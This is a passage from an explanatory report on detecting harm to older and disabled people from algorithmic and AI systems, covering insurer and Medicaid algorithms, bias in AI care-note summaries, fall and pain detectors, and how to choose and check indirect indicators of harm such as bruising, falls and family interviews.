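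The health research organisation KFF found that across the Medicare Advantage market in 2023, patients appealed 11.7% of refusals to authorise care in advance, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. The plaintiffs' appeal rate therefore looks low for this kind of insurance. A high reversal rate is a warning sign, but it is common across insurers, including for decisions made without such a tool, so it is not enough to show that nH Predict made matters worse.

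No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 the judge allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed and dismissed the rest. On 9 March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents in six of seven disputed categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadlines for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action on behalf of all affected members. By August the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence against repaying part of members' premiums, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

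Court cases can take longer than the people concerned have left to live. The amended *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2024) named eight plaintiffs, two of them estates. In July 2026, the *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) asked the court to replace another plaintiff, William Hull, with the executors of his estate.

### Deciding: home care in Arkansas

More is known about Arkansas, where the state used an algorithm openly. Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours of help at home a disabled person received under Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. That January the state merged two programmes into one, ARChoices, and began calculating the hours from an assessment questionnaire. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, federal officials had approved the merger on the understanding that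 the state would use an objective tool.

*Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyer who led the case against the state, reports that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the programme faced cuts. It describes people with cerebral palsy or quadriplegia who lost 20% to 50% of their care hours and then lay in their own waste, developed bed sores because nobody turned them, or missed medical appointments. Press and court records confirm that the cuts were widespread. The descriptions of physical harm come from the plaintiffs' side, and there appears to be no count of how many people developed bed sores.

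*ARChoices*, a fact sheet by Legal Aid of Arkansas, the charity that brought the case, reports that some people gained hours and that the department published no data on who had gained and who had lost. Around 100 people came to the charity within a year. Most had previously received at least 40 hours a week and had lost 20% to 60% of them. The charity concluded that the most severely disabled people had probably suffered most. That may be right, but people with the largest losses also had the strongest reason to look for a lawyer. If about 4,000 people lost hours, only about one in 40 came to the charity. Comparing everyone's hours before and after the change would have identified all of them in an afternoon, whether or not they had complained.

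Senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm. Lecher (2018) reported in *The Verge* that the litigation had also exposed mistakes. The software supplier had installed a version that ignored problems caused by diabetes, and a coding error for cerebral palsy had miscalculated the hours of hundreds of people, usually giving them fewer. An assessor in someone's home could see that the new allocation was too small but not that the code was wrong, and the recipient could not tell whether the cause was a mistake or a policy.

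The courts ruled on whether the state had given proper notice, and did not decide how much care anyone needed. In October 2016 a federal judge found that a 90-year-old woman's notice did not adequately explain why her hours were being cut (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*). In May 2018 a state judge ordered the department to stop using the formula because it had adopted it without adequate public notice (Associated Press, 2018). The state could not simply go back to the old method. A federal official wrote that nurses could not use their own discretion to set hours (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*).

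Arkansas introduced another system in 2019, and three people who lost some or all of their care under it sued. They settled in 2023 for $460,000, including legal costs, and the state agreed to improve the programme for all of its roughly 11,000 members, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three Disabled Arkansans Obtain Historic Settlement and Program Improvements* (2023). Plaintiffs in Nebraska have since brought a similar case, alleging that an algorithm cut home care for many people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, according to the National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services*.

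A list of harms for a system of this kind should separate a formula that works as designed but gives people too little care from one that was implemented incorrectly. A care worker or nurse can notice inadequate care from its effects, but only someone who recalculates individual cases by hand is likely to find an implementation error, and in Arkansas it took a lawsuit to find one.

### Writing: summaries and transcripts

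AI-written care notes can do harm long before anyone makes a decision. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a London School of Economics study, found differences between notes on men and women. The study used social workers' written descriptions of 617 older people from one London council. A language model produced a second version of each description with the person's gender changed and everything else the same. Four models then summarised both versions at six different lengths, which gave 29,616 summaries. Since each pair of descriptions contained the same facts apart from gender, a consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the summarising model.

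Meta's Llama 3 produced no significant differences between its summaries of men and women, but Google's Gemma did. Gemma's summaries of men contained about 5% more words on physical health and 8% more on mental health. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one pair of summaries, a man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman with the identical record had "subsequent health complications".

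The average gap is modest, and the published examples are among the clearest. But a social worker who reads only the second summary would not know about the delirium. Rickman also looked for invented illnesses by checking whether any of 54 medical terms appeared in a summary but not in the original. There were 18 such cases across all the summaries, so the differences came mainly from omissions. Somebody who checks a summary only for false statements will miss most of these differences. They have to list the needs in the original and see which ones the summary includes.

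The study did not track the care anyone received, so it does not show that any woman received fewer hours. It is also unclear whether the councils used Gemma. Murray (2025), in *UK: AI tools downplay women's health issues, study finds*, attributed the fault to tools used by more than half of England's councils, but acknowledged that there was little information about which models they had. Google replied that its teams would examine the findings, that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when a third already existed, and that the company had never said the model should be used for medical purposes. The portraits were also at most 500 words long, whereas a real file may cover decades and give a model far more to leave out.

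A council could use the method to compare ethnic groups, for example, but not to compare people who speak with people who do not. Changing "talks freely" to "does not speak" changes what the person needs, so the two summaries should differ. For people who cannot complain, a better test is to count how many of their recorded needs appear in the summary.

Evidence on transcription tools is less exact. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed social workers and managers in 17 local authorities, and Parker reports that staff had caught gibberish in place of names as well as the false warnings of suicidal thoughts. Some workers spent a few minutes checking a document and others spent hours. The interviews cover only errors that staff caught, so they cannot show the error rate or how many mistakes workers missed in a brief check. Social Work Today's *'Biased outputs' and 'hallucinations'* (2026)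 describes the evaluation of such tools so far as limited and light-touch.

The social workers were nevertheless overwhelmingly enthusiastic, and Parker acknowledges that the tools may produce notes as good as, or better than, those of an overstretched worker. Beam, which makes a tool called Magic Notes, commissioned its own research. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that practitioners spent less time on recording and engaged better with the people they supported. The practitioners also found inaccuracies and unfounded assumptions in the summaries, some of which took a long time to correct. Company-funded research is fairly credible when it reports faults in the company's own product, and these findings match the interviews.

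The social worker is the obvious person to notice a bad note, but only for a day or two, while she remembers the visit. Later readers have nothing to compare the note with, and later assessments may copy it, so an omission can last as long as the file does.

### Watching: pain and falls

A monitoring system that works well for one group may work badly for another. Software that scores pain from a face first has to locate the eyes, brows and mouth. *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations* (Taati et al., 2019) found that facial analysis software did this less accurately for older people with dementia than for those without it. Further training on older faces improved the results. A buyer should ask for results from people with dementia and not accept an average across all adults, although errors in locating facial features do not necessarily produce wrong pain scores, and current software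 may well do better.

A pain score is hard to check when the person cannot say how much something hurts. In 2017, Atee and colleagues tested PainChek, a pain-scoring app they invented, on care home residents with dementia. Its scores agreed closely with the Abbey Pain Scale, which a nurse fills in after watching the resident. This is good evidence that the app can reproduce a trained observer's judgement, but it does not show how often both are wrong. If a man's face has become rigid and he lies still when he is in pain, the nurse and the app may both give him a low score, and this would count as agreement.

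The truth is easier to establish for falls, but developers have often tested detectors on healthy volunteers who fall onto a mat. Bagalà and colleagues (2012) applied 13 methods for detecting falls from body-worn motion sensors to 29 real falls. Average sensitivity was 57%, and the best method reached 83%, well below the results on simulated falls. Those methods are old, and modern radars and cameras work quite differently, so the figures are weak evidence about products on sale now. The gap between staged and real falls is still a reason to ask whose falls a supplier used. The study did not compare people with dementia with anyone else. That comparison matters because a resident with advanced dementia may slide slowly off the mattress or sit down on the floor on purpose, and neither looks much like a volunteer toppling over.

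Small trials also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a detector catches all 12 falls among residents with dementia, its sensitivity in that group could still be as low as 78%, because a detector with 78% sensitivity would have about a 5% chance of catching all 12 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

### A completed table for a night-time fall detector

A hypothetical care home has 60 residents, each in a single room. Forty-two have dementia, and 25 cannot reliably use a call bell. A radar sensor in each ceiling alerts the night staff on their handsets when it detects somebody on the floor. Since installing the sensors, the home has replaced its two-hourly rounds with one at 11 pm and one at 6 am.

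Arithmetic helps to decide which failures matter most. Suppose there are ten falls a month between those two rounds, spread evenly over the night, and nobody else finds the residents. Under the old rounds, residents waited an hour on average, for a total of 120 hours on the floor a year. If the sensor detects 85% of falls and staff come at once, residents wait 3.5 hours on average after the other 18 falls, or 63 hours in total. The sensor almost halves the time residents spend on the floor, and any detection rate above about 71% would reduce it.

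The average could still hide a group that is worse off. If the sensor detects 95% of falls among residents who can call for help but only 60% among those who cannot, the second group's average wait rises from one hour to 1.4 hours (0.4 × 3.5). Because these residents will not report the longer wait, the home should list missed falls separately for them.

| Failure | Who is most affected | What it does to them | Who else could see it | How long it could stay hidden |
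|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor misses a fall | The 25 residents who cannot use a call bell | Hours on the floor; pain, cold, pressure sores, late treatment of a fracture | Staff on the 6 am round, if the resident is still on the floor | Up to seven hours for the fall; indefinitely for the sensor's failure, if staff record only "found on floor" |
| The sensor sends an alert but nobody comes | Residents whose rooms produce many false alarms | The same as a missed fall | A manager who compares alert times with arrival times | Until somebody makes that comparison |
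| A wardrobe blocks the sensor, or it loses its connection | One resident at a time | No protection at all, with fewer rounds than before | Maintenance staff; the supplier, if the system reports faults | Until the next test of that room |
| A software update lowers sensitivity | All 60 residents | More long waits throughout the home | The supplier; a manager who knows how many falls to expect | Months, because fewer alerts look like fewer falls |
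| False alarms bring staff into the room | Light sleepers and residents whom strangers frighten | Broken sleep, distress, daytime drowsiness | Night staff; relatives who find the resident asleep at visiting time | Weeks, because others may blame the dementia |
| Staff see residents less often at night | Residents who are wet, thirsty, breathless or frightened but have not fallen | Sore skin, dehydration, late treatment of illness | Day staff who wash and dress them | Months, because no alert concerns these needs |
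| Staff restrict a resident to stop the alerts | Residents who get up and walk at night | Bed rails, sedatives, loss of strength and freedom | Relatives; the doctor or pharmacist who reviews medicines | Until the next medicine or care review |
| The system records falls that did not happen, or omits real ones | Residents whose care plans draw on the fall count | Needless limits on walking, or no help to prevent the next fall | A physiotherapist who knows the resident | Until the next care review, and longer if staff copy the old figures |

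Several of these harms would occur even if every sensor worked perfectly. A supplier's accuracy figures don't measure whether anybody visits a thirsty resident at three in the morning, so the people who fill in the table should include a night care worker as well as somebody who understands the software. They should revise it whenever the supplier updates the system, the home changes its rounds, or a resident loses the ability to call for help. Where the last two columns amount to "nobody" and "indefinitely", waiting for a report is pointless, so before switching the system on, the home needs to choose another way to detect the harm. It may also have legal duties to monitor and report some of these failures.

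## Choosing indirect signs of harm

When a fall detector misses a fall and nobody can report it, a care home can still use proxy indicators, such as the number of residents staff find on the floor in the morning. These indicators cannot prove that anyone was harmed, but they help the home decide whose case to look into first. Choosing a poor indicator therefore means overlooking people who were harmed or spending hours on people who are fine.

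### Signs that care services already use

Care services watch for six signs in particular. Families at Muckamore noticed several of them long before managers acted.

| Sign | Harm it may indicate | Other common causes | Who outside the home may also record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained injuries | Assault, rough handling, a fall that nobody saw | Fragile skin, blood-thinning medicines | Emergency department |
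| Pressure ulcers | Staff left the person too long in one position | Poor circulation, the last weeks of life | Hospital, visiting nurse |
| Weight loss | Nobody helped with meals | Dementia, cancer, bad teeth | Family doctor, dietitian |
| Sedative use | Staff sedated the person for their own convenience | Serious mental illness | Pharmacy |
| Emergency admissions | Neglect, or illness that staff noticed late | Sudden illness that nobody could have prevented | Hospital |
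| Signs of pain or distress | Untreated pain, fear | Infection, hunger, dementia itself | Visiting doctor, often nobody |

Sedatives are on the list partly because the drugs are themselves dangerous. Antipsychotics, which can sedate people, are not approved for treating dementia, and American regulators have warned that they may increase the risk of death in people who have it, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents*.

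A sign that looks easy to count may still be hard to use if its severity is not recorded. *Nursing documentation of pressure ulcers in nursing homes* (Hansen and Fossum, 2016) compared the records of 155 patients with bedside examinations. The records contained 38 pressure ulcers and the examinations found 33, which is fairly close. But staff had not graded 45% of the ulcers they recorded, so a reader could not tell whether those were mild or deep.

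### How accurate the signs are

The most detailed evidence on bruises comes from California. Wiglesworth, Austin and colleagues (2009), in *Bruising as a Forensic Marker of Physical Elder Abuse*, studied 67 older people whom a panel of geriatricians had judged to be victims of physical abuse. The panel was not told about any bruises, so bruising could not influence its judgment. Before the panel decided, a nurse had examined each person's skin and found bruises on 48 of them (72%).

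Of those 48 people, 56% had a bruise at least 5 cm across, compared with 7% of 68 older people with accidental bruises. As a test for abuse, a large bruise therefore had a sensitivity of about 40% (0.72 × 0.56). The abused group also had more bruises on the face and neck, the outer right arm and the back.

The 40% could be too high or too low. Half of accidental bruises disappear within six days, and the nurse saw people ten days after the abuse on average, so some bruises had probably healed. But all the victims had come to the attention of social services, in some cases perhaps because somebody saw a bruise. The result may also not apply to care homes. Nearly all the victims lived in the community, relatives had committed most of the abuse, and only three of the 67 lacked the capacity to decide whether to take part.

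One of the clearest differences between the groups was whether people could explain their bruises. Among those who answered for themselves, 91% of the abused group knew the cause of at least one bruise, compared with 29% of the comparison group. All eight bruised victims with signs of cognitive impairment gave a cause, so a person with dementia is worth asking before relying on an indirect sign. Asking someone else is riskier. In one case, the alleged abuser answered on the victim's behalf and called four bruises accidental.

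No known physical sign proves elder abuse by itself, according to *Types, characteristics and anatomic location of physical signs in elder abuse*, a review of 24 studies by van Houten, Vloet and colleagues (2021). One of those studies compared victims in successful prosecutions with people who had fallen. UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching digest for emergency doctors, reports that 67% of the victims and 28% of those who fell had injuries to the face, teeth or neck. Another 22% of victims had no visible injury, even though prosecutors presumably favoured cases with good evidence.

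Emergency visits cover a wider range of harm. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Incidents of Potential Abuse and Neglect at Skilled Nursing Facilities* (2019) used 580 diagnosis codes that auditors considered high-risk, from head injuries to pneumonia caused by inhaled food. The auditors found 37,607 emergency claims with these codes for nursing home residents in 2016. State officials reviewed the records for 256 of the claims and judged that 51 involved potential abuse or neglect, or a suspicious, unexplained injury. The positive predictive value was therefore about one in five, and lower counting only confirmed abuse or neglect.

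Most of the incidents the indicator found were new to the authorities, because the nursing homes had failed to report 43 of the 51 to the state.

A narrower search is more precise. *CMS Can Do More To Leverage Medicare Claims Data* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) describes an audit of claims whose diagnosis codes explicitly mentioned abuse or neglect. In 93 of 100 sampled claims, the medical records contained evidence of abuse or neglect. This audit covered everyone on Medicare, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The main difference is that a doctor must already suspect abuse to use an explicit code, while the broad list can pick up a resident whose broken thigh bone raised no suspicion. Neither audit could measure sensitivity, because a resident who never reached a hospital had no hospital claim.

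Behaviour is the weakest of the signs with good data. For the PAIC15, an observer watches someone for three minutes and scores 15 possible signs of pain, such as groaning, from 0 to 3. In a study of 238 Dutch nursing home residents with dementia, *Probable Pain on the Pain Assessment in Impaired Cognition (PAIC15) Instrument* (van der Steen, Westzaan and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with the residents' own answers about whether they were in pain.

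With a threshold of 3 points, the scale flagged 33 of the 48 residents who reported pain, a sensitivity of 69%. Its specificity, the share of residents who did not report pain and were left unflagged, was only 49%. About 30% of the flagged residents said they were in pain, compared with 24% of everyone who could answer, so a flag was only weak evidence of pain. Two months later, sensitivity was 71% and specificity was 61%.

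PAIC15 scores correlated far more strongly with scores on another observational scale, the PAINAD (0.72), than with the residents' answers (0.09). Two scales that both count groaning will agree whether or not the groaning means pain. A review, *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, found that observers using the PAINAD agree closely with one another, but found inadequate evidence that its scores change when pain does. The agreement between the PainChek app and a nurse's scale likewise doesn't show that either one measures pain.

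The scales may still be useful. Observers in the Dutch study seldom watched residents during washing or dressing, when pain is easier to see, and earlier research found correlations of around 0.5 during movement. Residents with dementia may also misreport their pain. The comparison with self-report could not include the 17% who were unable to answer, who are the people for whom such scales matter most.

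### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate indicator produces mostly false alarms when harm is uncommon. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 residents in a group of homes came to harm last month, and an indicator has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 16 of the harmed residents and misses four. It also flags 49 of the 980 unharmed residents, or 5%. Only 16 of the 65 flags are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 25%.

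The indicator may still be worth having. If a senior nurse needs an hour to look into each flag, she spends about four hours per harmed resident found, compared with 50 hours per harmed resident found if she checked all 1,000 residents. But only one flag in four is real, so a flag is a reason to examine the resident and far too weak a reason to accuse a carer.

Reducing false alarms improves the positive predictive value more than catching the last few harms does. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase the positive predictive value only to 29%, while raising the specificity to 99% would increase it to 62%.

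Another option is to add a second indicator. The table assumes that the second is as accurate as the first and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for flagging a resident | Harmed residents found | Harmed residents missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 16 | 4 | 49 | 25% |
| Both indicators | 13 | 7 | 2 | 84% |
| Either indicator | 19 | 1 | 96 | 17% |

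Errors in real indicators are seldom independent. A frail resident on blood thinners may bruise easily and also go to hospital often, so both signs can falsely suggest harm in the same person. Requiring both signs would then produce more false alarms than the table shows. Accepting either sign alone makes sense for serious harms that someone can check quickly, such as a resident waiting a long time on the floor for help.

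### Falls that nursing homes left out

An indicator also depends on who records it. American nursing homes must file an assessment when a resident goes into hospital and record in it any fall that caused a major injury. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has used these assessments to calculate the fall rates on Care Compare, a public website for choosing a nursing home.

*Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2025) checked nursing home assessments against hospital claims, which the homes did not control. Investigators searched claims from July 2022 to June 2023 for falls that had caused fractures, dislocations or serious head injuries. They matched each claim to a nursing home assessment dated within a day of the hospital admission and checked whether the home had recorded the fall.

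The homes did not report 18,369 of 42,236 falls, or 43%. In companion data covering slightly more falls, the HHS Office of Inspector General counted 1,911 residents who died during the hospital stay. Home care agencies failed to report more than half of such falls among their patients, according to the office's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls*.

For-profit homes left out 45% of falls, non-profit homes 39% and government-owned homes 33%. The share left out ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC. It was 54% for residents who had stayed 100 days or less and 27% for those who had stayed longer. Many people with advanced dementia live in a home for years, so the overall 43% may overstate the share of their falls that was left out.

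Homes with the lowest published fall rates, 2% or less, failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls in the hospital claims, compared with about one-third for homes with the highest rates, 5% or more. One large home in New York reported three of its 13 serious falls. Its published rate was 1.3%, well below the national average of 3.4%, and it had the top overall rating of five stars.

If the same shares of all falls with major injury were missing, a home with a published rate of 2% would have a real rate of 6%, and a home with a published rate of 5% would have a real rate of 7.5%. A family would think the first home less than half as risky as the second, when its real rate was only a fifth lower.

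This pattern is partly arithmetic, because leaving out falls lowers a home's published rate even if nobody means to deceive. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (Sanghavi and Chen, 2023) provides data on whether the homes that underreported really had fewer falls, covering 13,179 homes between 2011 and 2017. Homes that reported fewer than half of their serious falls had 1.2 hospital admissions for falls per 100 long-stay residents and a published fall rate of 2.6%. Homes that reported more than 80% had 1.3 admissions per 100 and a published rate of 3.7%. The homes that reported less were about 8% better by hospital admissions, but looked about 30% better on the website.

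Sanghavi and Chen also found that homes reported 68% of the serious pressure ulcers that led to a hospital stay. In states where homes reported more of their falls, they tended to report fewer of their ulcers. An inspector who finds one accurate count should not assume the others are accurate.

The 2025 study did not investigate why homes left falls out. In the 2019 audit of emergency visits, 35 homes explained why they had not reported an incident, and they generally said they had not believed it met the reporting rules. The auditors partly blamed unclear guidance. An honest misunderstanding lowers the count just as concealment does, so whatever the reason, **an indicator should come from someone with no stake in it**, or the organisation should at least check it against such a source.

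Hospital claims are independent evidence, but they cover only injuries that reached a hospital, and they arrive late. HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS Could Use Medicare Data To Identify Instances of Potential Abuse* records that CMS raised the delay as an objection when auditors urged it to search claims for signs of abuse. The auditors disagreed, but the objection is fair if the aim is to stop abuse happening this week. A home can use its own log for speed and compare it with hospital records every few months.

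In November 2025, CMS released specifications for a new falls measure that uses hospital claims as well as assessments, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026). The office still lists both of its recommendations to CMS as unimplemented, with an update due in January 2027.

### Telling harm from illness

Bruises, agitation and weight loss are common in advanced dementia even when care is good, so people can easily suspect harm wrongly or explain real harm away. *Pain Assessment for Individuals with Advanced Dementia in Care Homes*, a systematic review, describes a 2018 study by Nowak and colleagues in which nursing home residents with major behavioural disturbances received more sedatives, but high scores on a pain scale did not lead to painkillers. The review points out weaknesses in the study, including its choice of pain scale, but the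 study's suggestion that staff sedate some residents who need pain relief is plausible. Sedated residents also groan and fidget less, so sedation can lower a pain score without relieving any pain.

An indirect sign can also appear when there is no harm. Many agitated residents, for example, are not in pain. Van der Steen and colleagues note that better pain management can reduce difficult behaviour, but that studies following residents over time have found only weak links between the two.

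Comparing a person with their own past makes it much easier to tell harm from the symptoms of an existing illness. Suppose a woman with dementia asks a voice assistant 30 times a day what day it is. The repetition is probably a symptom of her illness. If the number jumps to 90 in the week after a software update, gradual memory loss is unlikely to be the reason. An infection could cause such a sudden change, so a doctor should check for one. If several other users also start repeating themselves that week, the update becomes the most likely cause.

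Adjusting for illness can hide harm. Suppose a care home keeps residents in bed to stop a fall detector from sounding, and they lose the strength to walk. An analyst who compares them with equally weak residents elsewhere will miss the harm, because the comparison counts their lost strength as part of their illness. The analyst should adjust only for health recorded before the home began using the system.

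### Indicators for AI systems

The same reasoning yields indicators of harm from AI. The last two in the table rest on measures or methods already used elsewhere. The others are proposals based on how these systems can fail, and an organisation should check how many of the first 50 or 100 flags they raise point to real harm before relying on them.

| Indicator | What it may reveal | How it can mislead | Status |
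|---|---|---|---|
| Staff override or correct the output | Scores, notes or advice that are often wrong | Few overrides can mean that nobody checks | Proposal |
| Alerts stop or become rare | A blocked sensor, a lost connection, a bad update | The resident may be in hospital, or simply well | Proposal |
| Use at night rises | Distress, sleeplessness, dependence on a companion app | Some people have always slept badly | Proposal |
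| The user repeats a question | Answers that the person cannot follow or remember | Repetition is a symptom of dementia | Proposal |
| Spending rises | Purchases that the person did not understand, or a scam | A relative may be using the account | Proposal |
| Reviewers reverse decisions on appeal | A tool or policy that refuses care wrongly | People who cannot appeal are missing | Published for American insurers, but not as a test of AI |
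| Outcomes change after rollout, compared with similar sites | Harm from any cause, including harms nobody listed | The sites may differ in other ways | Established way of evaluating changes in care |

Counts of staff overrides are most useful when the organisation keeps separate counts for people who can complain and people who cannot. If nurses in a care home raise the software's pain score for 5% of residents who can speak and 20% of those who can't, the software probably underestimates pain in the second group. A total for the whole home would hide this. Override counts are no use where staff have no power to override, as with the Australian algorithm that sets older people's care funding.

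Counting alerts is a slow way to detect that a fall detector has got worse. In the example of the 60-bed home, residents have ten falls a month between the night rounds and the sensors detect 85% of them, so staff should receive about 8.5 genuine alerts a month. Suppose an update reduces the detection rate to 50%, and staff receive five the next month. If falls happen at random at a steady rate, five or fewer alerts would occur in about 15% of months even with the detector still working at 85%. The manager would need roughly three months of low counts before chance became an unlikely explanation. She would then have 15 alerts instead of the expected 25 or 26, and a total that low would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

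A faster method is to count the residents whom staff find on the floor with no earlier alert. These cases would average 1.5 a month before the update and five a month afterwards. Five or more would occur by chance in only about 2% of normal months, so a single month with that many is strong evidence. This assumes that fallen residents stay on the floor until the morning round and that staff record them honestly. Where possible, it is better to count the failure itself, because a rise from a small number is easier to notice than a dip in a large one.

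The rule about having no stake applies to suppliers and to managers who championed a purchase. With AI, the indicator should also not come from the system being tested. A detector that misses falls will produce a low fall count, and software that underestimates a resident's pain will make him appear comfortable. Software that writes care notes can distort any indicator drawn from those notes. If recorded bruises drop by a third after a home adopts a transcription tool, residents may be safer, or the tool may be leaving bruises out of the notes.

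Usage figures are better at detecting harms that build up, such as a growing attachment to a companion app, than harm from a single disastrous conversation. Thongbue Wongbandue's chat was only about a thousand words long, so a threshold for heavy use might well have missed him. For spending, a bank statement is a better source than the app's purchase history because it also shows payments made outside the app.

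Appeal reversals are weak evidence of harm when few people appeal, as in the dispute over nH Predict. An organisation that makes decisions about people who cannot appeal needs a sign of harm that requires no action from them. It could compare the share of people who return to hospital within 30 days of losing a service with the share among people who kept it. Those who kept it were probably already sicker, so even equal rates would be a warning.

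Comparing outcomes before and after rollout can reveal harms that nobody thought to list, but outcomes can also change for other reasons, so the comparison should include similar places without the system. Suppose ten homes install a fall detector and reduce their night rounds, and emergency admissions rise from 20 to 22 per home over the year. If admissions rose from 20 to 25 in ten similar homes without the detector, perhaps because of a bad flu season, the homes with the detector had three fewer admissions each than expected. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the detector. The result is more convincing if the analyst chose the comparison homes and the outcome beforehand, and if admissions in the two groups had moved in parallel for several years before the rollout.

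A single home can rarely use this method. A home that expects 20 admissions a year will have 25 or more by chance in about one year in six. If ten such homes together expect 200, a total of 250 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. A large care group, a public authority or the developer should therefore make the comparison, using admissions data from an independent source.

### When an indicator becomes a target

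People judged by an indicator have a reason to improve the number in whatever way is easiest. Medicare publishes the share of residents in each nursing home who receive an antipsychotic, and this share affects the home's star rating. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the measure excludes residents diagnosed with schizophrenia. The exclusion is reasonable because antipsychotics are a standard treatment for the condition, but it lets a home improve its rating either by prescribing less or by adding schizophrenia diagnoses.

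The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* reports that some homes added diagnoses. According to HealthDay's *Nursing Homes Accused of False Diagnoses to Hide Drug Use*, the investigators reviewed inspection reports from 40 homes and concluded that the false diagnoses had inflated star ratings and bypassed safeguards for residents. That sample is large enough to establish that the practice exists, but not how common it is.

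An earlier analysis by the HHS Office of Inspector General counted residents whom nursing homes had recorded as having schizophrenia but who had no such diagnosis in their Medicare claims. Their number almost tripled between 2015 and 2019, and in 99 homes they made up at least a fifth of all residents. A missing claim does not prove that a diagnosis is false, but schizophrenia is rare enough that it is hard to believe a fifth of a home's residents have it.

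People can game an indicator of AI harm without falsifying any records. A supplier can reduce false alarms by making a fall detector less sensitive. A manager who wants a transcription tool to look accurate can give social workers less time to correct its notes, and an insurer can reduce how many of its decisions are reversed by making appeals harder. Each change may have a respectable reason. For example, a less sensitive fall detector may let residents sleep.

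One defence is to pair each indicator with another that would get worse if somebody gamed the first. False alarms can be paired with the number of residents found on the floor without an alert, corrections with the time staff spend checking, and reversed decisions with the share of people who appeal. Antipsychotic use can be paired with new schizophrenia diagnoses and prescriptions for other sedating drugs. A regulator can also keep one indicator, such as hospital admissions for pressure ulcers, out of the ratings. If the published figures improve for two years while the unrated one stays flat, the regulator should examine how homes are recording harm before crediting them with better care.

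## Asking families, care workers and advocates

Bruises, weight loss and alert counts can draw attention to a resident, but it is rarely possible to tell from them what happened to her. A daughter, a night care worker or an advocate may know, and may say so when asked, even if they would never file a complaint. When someone asks them, they don't have to find the right form or decide alone whether an event is serious enough to report. If the care home calls every family, no family stands out as the one that complains. The home also learns how many people had nothing to report and how many it failed to reach.

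Reporting rates suggest that asking makes a large difference. *Families as Partners in Hospital Error and Adverse Event Surveillance* (Khan, Coffey and colleagues, 2017) found that 26% of relatives reported at least one incident when interviewed. An earlier study by the same group, which used a written questionnaire at discharge, got 9%. The 2017 paper also cites an American hotline that took safety reports from patients and relatives by telephone or online, and had a reporting rate of 0.04%. The three projects took place in different hospitals, so the way of asking may not explain the whole difference, but it is hard to think of anything else that could explain most of the 600-fold gap between the hotline and the interviews.

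### Interviews in four children's hospitals

Khan and colleagues studied 989 children in four American hospitals between December 2014 and July 2015. Research assistants interviewed a parent or other carer every seven days and again before discharge, and 717 families took part. The interviewer gave examples of safety problems, such as a delay or a medication mix-up, then asked whether the child had got worse, or nearly had, because of medical care, something staff had failed to do, or something they should not have done. The interviewer also asked about harmless mistakes and anything else that had upset the family. An interview took three to five minutes if the family had no concerns and 10 to 15 if it did.

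Research nurses and doctors read every child's medical record daily, along with incident reports and short surveys of staff. Pairs of physicians then judged each possible incident from any source. Families raised 97 safety concerns about the wards in the study, and the physicians confirmed 50 as errors or harms. Of those 50, 33 were adverse events, so about a third of all the concerns families raised identified actual harm. Even the physicians initially agreed on only 68% of incidents when classifying them as harm, a harmless error or neither.

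At the three hospitals that supplied their incident reports, families reported errors at 5.0 times the rate in those reports and adverse events at 2.9 times the rate. The samples were small, so the true ratios could plausibly range from 1.9 to 13 for errors and from 1.2 to 6.7 for adverse events.

Across all four hospitals, however, families were the only source for just eight of the 113 known adverse events. The daily record review had already found most of the others. How much families add therefore depends on what else an organisation does to detect harm. In the three hospitals with incident reports, those reports covered seven of 71 adverse events and families reported 20, with two events in both groups. A hospital that relied on incident reports would have raised its total from seven to 25 by interviewing families. A care home that has just installed an AI system is much more like that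 hospital than like a research team that reads every file every day. The eight events that only families reported are also important despite being few, because the physicians judged seven of them preventable. In one, a nurse did not clear a choking baby's airway when the baby's mother asked.

Families reported 29% of the known adverse events. Some other events presumably appeared in none of the sources, so the share of all adverse events that families reported was lower. It would probably be lower still in a care home. Parents often spend much of the day at a child's bedside, know what the child is normally like, and have only a few days to remember, since the average hospital stay was 4.6 days. Families who were present more reported more adverse events. A son who visits his mother every other Sunday sees her for only a few hours in two weeks, and he can easily attribute any decline to her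 dementia.

Parents who had not finished high school reported adverse events at about 0.3 times the rate of those who had been to college, after adjustment for other differences. This estimate is rough because only 26 parents had not finished high school, but it is a reason not to treat a family's silence as proof of good care.

### The Michigan telephone surveys

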